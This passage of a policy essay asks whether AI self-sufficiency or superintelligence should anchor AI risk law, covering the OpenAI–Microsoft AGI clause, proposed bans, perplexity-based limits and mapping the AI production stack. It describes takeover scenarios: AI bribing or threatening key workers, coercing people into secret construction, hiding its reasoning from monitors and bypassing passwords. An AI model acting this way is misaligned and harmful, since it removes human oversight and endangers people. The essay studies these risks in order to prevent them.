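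More evidence about how much AI depends on people might narrow the dispute about extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used AI to analyse arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both considered extinction unacceptable, but disagreed about matters such as whether people could recover from AI failures. Recovery should be easier while the AI still needs human help.

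### States that don't need their citizens

Automation could leave ordinary people powerless even if every AI followed its instructions. Binder observes that governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has helped keep governments accountable. A government whose machines produced its revenue and fought its wars would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and Binder fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

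*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the same comparison. People might keep voting while their wishes had less and less influence on important decisions, and the government would lose little by restricting their freedoms.

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which have used oil money to fund public jobs and services. A government that doesn't need its people can still be generous to them, but they have little power to make it do so.

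This danger would begin well before AI became self-sufficient. Suppose a country of 50 million people needed only 500,000 of them to keep its machines running. Its AI would fail Cotra's test badly, and those workers could still halt the economy by striking. But the government could buy their loyalty, and a strike by the other 99% of the population would not stop the machines.

The second ending of AI 2027 comes close to this. The United States slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee mostly uses its power well, but AI 2027 warns that rulers with completely loyal AI would not have to obey the law or listen to the public or even their former allies.

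Countries might also stop needing one another. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about drone fleets, automation lets each state make more for itself and trade less. Governments then come to see their neighbours as expendable and assume the feeling is mutual, so they prepare for war.

Binder does not think any of this is inevitable. The machines that make drones could also build houses and hospitals, and he estimates that within about a decade of full automation everyone could live as well as a wealthy American does now. He thinks the main obstacles would be political.

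### Dangers that each concept misses

In arguments about superintelligence, an AI with no robots might gain control by outplanning its opponents and persuading people to help. Self-sufficiency can't explain how this could happen, and anyone who watched only for robots in mines and power stations could miss it.

But focusing on superintelligence can make less intelligent AI look safer than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more limited systems can be hard to control if people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Binder's petrostates need only AI that can do ordinary work. Calling an AI superintelligent also doesn't establish whether it would survive our deaths, and so whether it has a practical reason to keep us alive.

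| Danger | Does the AI have to be self-sufficient? | Does it have to be superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately kills everyone and lives on | Yes, or able to become so before supplies run out | No, but it would help greatly |
| AI kills everyone and then fails | No, but it must outlast the survivors | No, but it would help greatly |
| AI takes control and keeps human workers | No | Not necessarily, but it would make takeover much easier |
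| War or human misuse of AI kills most people | No | No |
| A machine economy gradually crowds people out until they starve | Very nearly | No |
| Governments stop answering to their citizens | No, if machines do most of the work and fighting | No |

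## What would the definition change in law and policy?

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces this arrangement to Microsoft's investment in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that the clause let one side decide when this had happened, by giving OpenAI's board the exclusive authority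 to declare AGI.

Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to documents quoted by Willison. The ability to generate profits is harder to measure than the profits themselves, and OpenAI might have claimed it years before earning the money. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* predicted that such an opaque agreement, with so much at stake, would almost inevitably lead to a contractual dispute.

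The companies rewrote the terms in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Verification by the panel would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030.

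The leaders of both companies seemed to think little of the concept. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before signing.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. An amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April made that definition irrelevant. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said in September he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but by then AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

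Calendar dates and a cap on payments had replaced the definition, presumably because a date can be checked without a panel of experts. If such a contract had used Buterin's definition, the panel could easily have rejected a claim that AI was able to carry on civilization, but it could not have confirmed one. Microsoft would have kept its rights for longer, and OpenAI would have had an unusual commercial interest in other companies automating their mines.

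### Whom would the present rules cover?

A law aimed at superintelligence could miss AI that can keep running without people but is no more intelligent than they are. To see which rules and proposals have this gap, suppose that AI systems with roughly human abilities use robots to run every mine, chip plant and power station. These systems are self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, at least if we set aside the requirement to keep growing, but none of them is a superintelligence.

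The European Union's AI Act would cover the models behind AI systems that could sustain civilization without humans. It applies to "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and imposes stricter duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Developers passed that threshold years ago with systems that were far from able to sustain civilization. The Act's preamble also mentions the risk of models copying themselves, but this refers to copying software, not building chip plants.

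However, the stricter duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, fall on the model's provider. These duties would be much the same no matter how many people the economy still needed.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Their definition of superintelligence would cover much AI that most writers would call AGI. Their summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

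A general-purpose model that could run mines and power stations would almost certainly meet the first part of this definition, so the bill would ban it well before it became self-sufficient. Some models already on sale might also meet that part, since they match people at a broad range of tasks while failing at many others. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the target as AI that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which is a much higher standard. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, so the standard a court applied would matter a great deal.

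The second part of the definition would cover an AI that could take over by persuading people to help it, even if it had no robots. A test for self-sufficiency would miss such an AI.

The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. New systems would then need approval. Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, but that it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

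In March, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill would limit a self-sufficient population of AIs and a superintelligence equally, since both need data centres to run. But it covers only one step of AI production in one country, and existing data centres could keep operating while robots took over the other steps.

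A 2026 U.S. Senate draft of that bill quotes a 2025 public statement signed by, among others, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement is about AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so it would not cover machines that ran the world's industry with ordinary human ability.

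### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

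To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words and the model gave the *i*-th word a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it, the perplexity is:

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If that probability rose to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

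Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, which makes it attractive for an agreement between rivals. But it is a poor guide to self-sufficiency, because a model's perplexity would stay the same even if companies put the model into a hundred million robots and dismissed their staff. It also measures how well a model predicts text, not how its abilities compare with a person's, so someone would still have to decide which score means a model is too far ahead of people.

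The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, so it might restrict human-level AI that had learned to hide its reasoning. Otherwise, a limit on how far AI may surpass people would not affect human-level AI. Constantin also notes that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

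Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever proposed strong public oversight of the most powerful AI systems in OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*. They warned against weakening this focus by applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Their advice would be bad for AI that could outlive us, though it is reasonable for a bank's chatbot.

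Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Slower AI research would delay self-sufficiency if Cotra is right that such research will teach AI physical skills, but a two-week wait is short compared with a forecast measured in years.

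### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre's proposal in Keep the Future Human comes closer to the right target. He would prohibit AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he calls "full" AGI, and he emphasises that it would need no help or oversight. He would enforce the ban partly through legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. He would still allow "Tool AI", which adds to people's abilities and stays under guaranteed control. A program that predicts protein structures, for example, is highly intelligent in its field but has little generality or autonomy.

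Autonomy is the element that matters most for self-sufficiency. If every AI needed a person to start each job and approve the result, no population of AIs could survive without humans, however intelligent they were. A strictly enforced limit on autonomy would therefore prevent self-sufficiency without anyone having to measure how self-sufficient AIs are.

Aguirre's standard for intelligence may leave a gap, because his full AGI must perform at least as well as top experts. An economy could run on millions of specialised AIs, each no broader or more skilled than a human electrician. Each might be lawful by itself, even if together they had all the autonomy and generality that he wants to prevent in a single system. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a court would likewise have to decide whether a million cooperating machines were one "artificial intelligence system". A law could close the gap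 by applying its tests to groups of AIs that work together.

### Could self-sufficiency be a legal trigger?

A law that banned self-sufficient AI by name would have a clear purpose, because people can easily understand why it matters whether machines still depend on humans. Legislators would not have to settle whether a model really understands what it writes, and the ban would clearly not cover AI office assistants.

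But the ban would be very hard to apply. In Cotra's forecast, nobody knows for a period whether the last few human workers are replaceable, so a regulator could not certify that AI had reached the threshold until well after it had. By then AI might already have taken over with human workers still in place, which is one reason Cotra wrote that "we certainly shouldn't wait" to introduce safeguards. A rule that took effect only at the threshold would also start just when people could no longer enforce it by refusing to work.

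It is also unclear who would be breaking the law. Suppose the last essential human job is repairing power lines, and an electricity company in Chile that has never trained a model buys robots to do it. The Californian developer whose software controls the robots did nothing new that day and may not know about the purchase. Each of the thousands of companies in the production stack could truthfully say that its automation made AI only slightly more independent.

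A company might also evade the ban by keeping a few people in jobs that the machines could do. If ten technicians had the only passwords to a chip plant's control system, the plant would seem to depend on them, but that dependence would end as soon as an AI found a way around the passwords.

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by regulating individual sites. They might require a special licence for any chip plant or power station able to run for 30 days without anyone touching it. The owner would be responsible, and inspectors could test the site by keeping the staff out, though the lost output might make this expensive. The rule would apply long before the whole economy could run without people. It would also apply to a remote hydroelectric dam with very reliable turbines and no AI, so inspectors would have to consider what happened when something broke.

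The definition looks more useful for deciding how strict other rules should be. A regulator considering whether to approve a new model could ask how much human help AI would need if the model spread through industry. The less help it would need, the stronger the evidence of safety the regulator could require. The regulator would use self-sufficiency only to judge the stakes, and would assess the model's own behaviour with other tests.

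### A map of who does what

Cotra's proposed map of the AI production stack would give regulators evidence for such judgements. A useful map would record what each site makes, where its inputs come from, which jobs people still do there, and what stockpiles it holds, since stockpiles can hide a site's dependence on people for years.

No such detailed map exists, but researchers have designed something similar for AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics of how far AI has taken over the work of improving AI and whether people can still oversee it. Five of the metrics come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from daily operations and four from company records, such as headcount and spending.

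One experiment would give the same research tasks to AI alone, people alone, and both together, and the results would correspond to A, H and Y in Cotra's levels of automation. If AI did better alone than with people, that would be a sign of supremacy, at least on those tasks. Chan and colleagues caution that the result would depend on how skilled the people were and how they were allowed to work with the AI.

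Other proposed metrics concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They include how often AI takes part in important decisions and how many defects get into its work. Either number could rise harmlessly by itself, but a rise in both would be a serious warning.

Many of these metrics have a natural equivalent in a factory. The right-hand column below adapts them to physical industry, which Chan and colleagues did not attempt.

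| Metric for AI research | Possible equivalent in a chip plant or power grid |
|---|---|
| Results of AI alone, people alone, and both together | Output of one production line under each arrangement |
| How researchers divide their time | Hours that workers spend repairing or correcting machines |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Number of workers able to do each essential job |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Machinery as a share of all spending |
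| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Controls that machines may operate without human approval |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of oversight | Machine errors, by whether workers checked the result |

Some of these would need careful interpretation. A chip plant already spends heavily on machinery but still can't run without its technicians, so a high share of spending on machines is weak evidence that a plant could run without people. The map would also need information that none of the 14 metrics covers, above all the links between sites and the size of their stocks, because a copper smelter is harder to study in isolation than a research laboratory.

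Getting the data may be harder than choosing what to collect. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, found that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. New transparency laws did not focus on this research. A map of the production stack would also need cooperation from chemical suppliers and grid operators, most of whom have never thought of themselves as part of the AI industry.

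Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics and perhaps publish only industry totals. The same arrangement would suit the production stack. A public map identifying the 40 people who kept an essential factory running would help saboteurs, and an AI trying to take over could use it to decide whom to bribe or threaten. Publishing the number of workers in each type of job would reveal much less and still show the trend.

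Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate greatly in secret inside companies. Mines and power stations are easier to watch, but Cotra accepts that AIs might manipulate or coerce people into building what the AIs need, perhaps secretly. Owners who took part would be unlikely to report it, so inspectors should compare owners' reports with independent records, such as electricity use and shipments of robots.

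Better data might still not produce agreement. Toner and colleagues doubted that new evidence would settle the dispute between workshop participants, because their assumptions about AI research differed so much. Similarly, Cotra would count specialised robots as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would not. People with opposing views could help by writing down in advance which numbers on the map would change their minds.

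### Keeping people essential on purpose

Governments could go beyond monitoring and try to keep AI dependent on people. In a June 2026 blog post quoted in The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They thought it would be dangerous and unfulfilling. A country that agreed could reserve some jobs for humans, such as restarting a power station or servicing lithography machines.

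Paying 50,000 people at critical points $100,000 a year each would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of what the world spent on chips in 2024. Slower growth would cost more. In an economy that doubled every year, the same jobs would require 100,000 people in the second year and more than 50 million after ten, unless each person could handle more and more machines. If a shortage of trained people lengthened an automated economy's doubling time from Binder's 15 months to two years, the economy after a decade would be an eighth of the size it could have been.

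Binder objects that competitors would not accept this cost, so the factories would move to wherever the robots were legal. AI companies already complain of the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI's leaders wrote that pausing work on their most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Sanders and Casar would address foreign competition by directing the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. Those agreements would concern superintelligence, but a treaty to reserve jobs for humans would have to cover far more companies.

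The policy might work better where there is only one supplier, as with the most advanced lithography machines. If the Dutch government required ASML's engineers to do certain repairs in person, chip makers everywhere would have to accept it, at least until someone else learned to build the machines. The rule would give other countries another reason to try to develop them.

Reserving jobs for humans by law has a more basic problem, which is that nobody would be left to enforce the law if everyone died. Robots that had been forbidden to repair power lines could then start doing so if they were able to. People would remain essential only if AI lacked the skill or the equipment. A government that wanted AI to actually depend on people would have to prevent companies from building suitable robots, or from training AI on what engineers know. That would mean giving up safer mines and cheaper electricity,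 and asking experts not to write down knowledge that their own successors might need.
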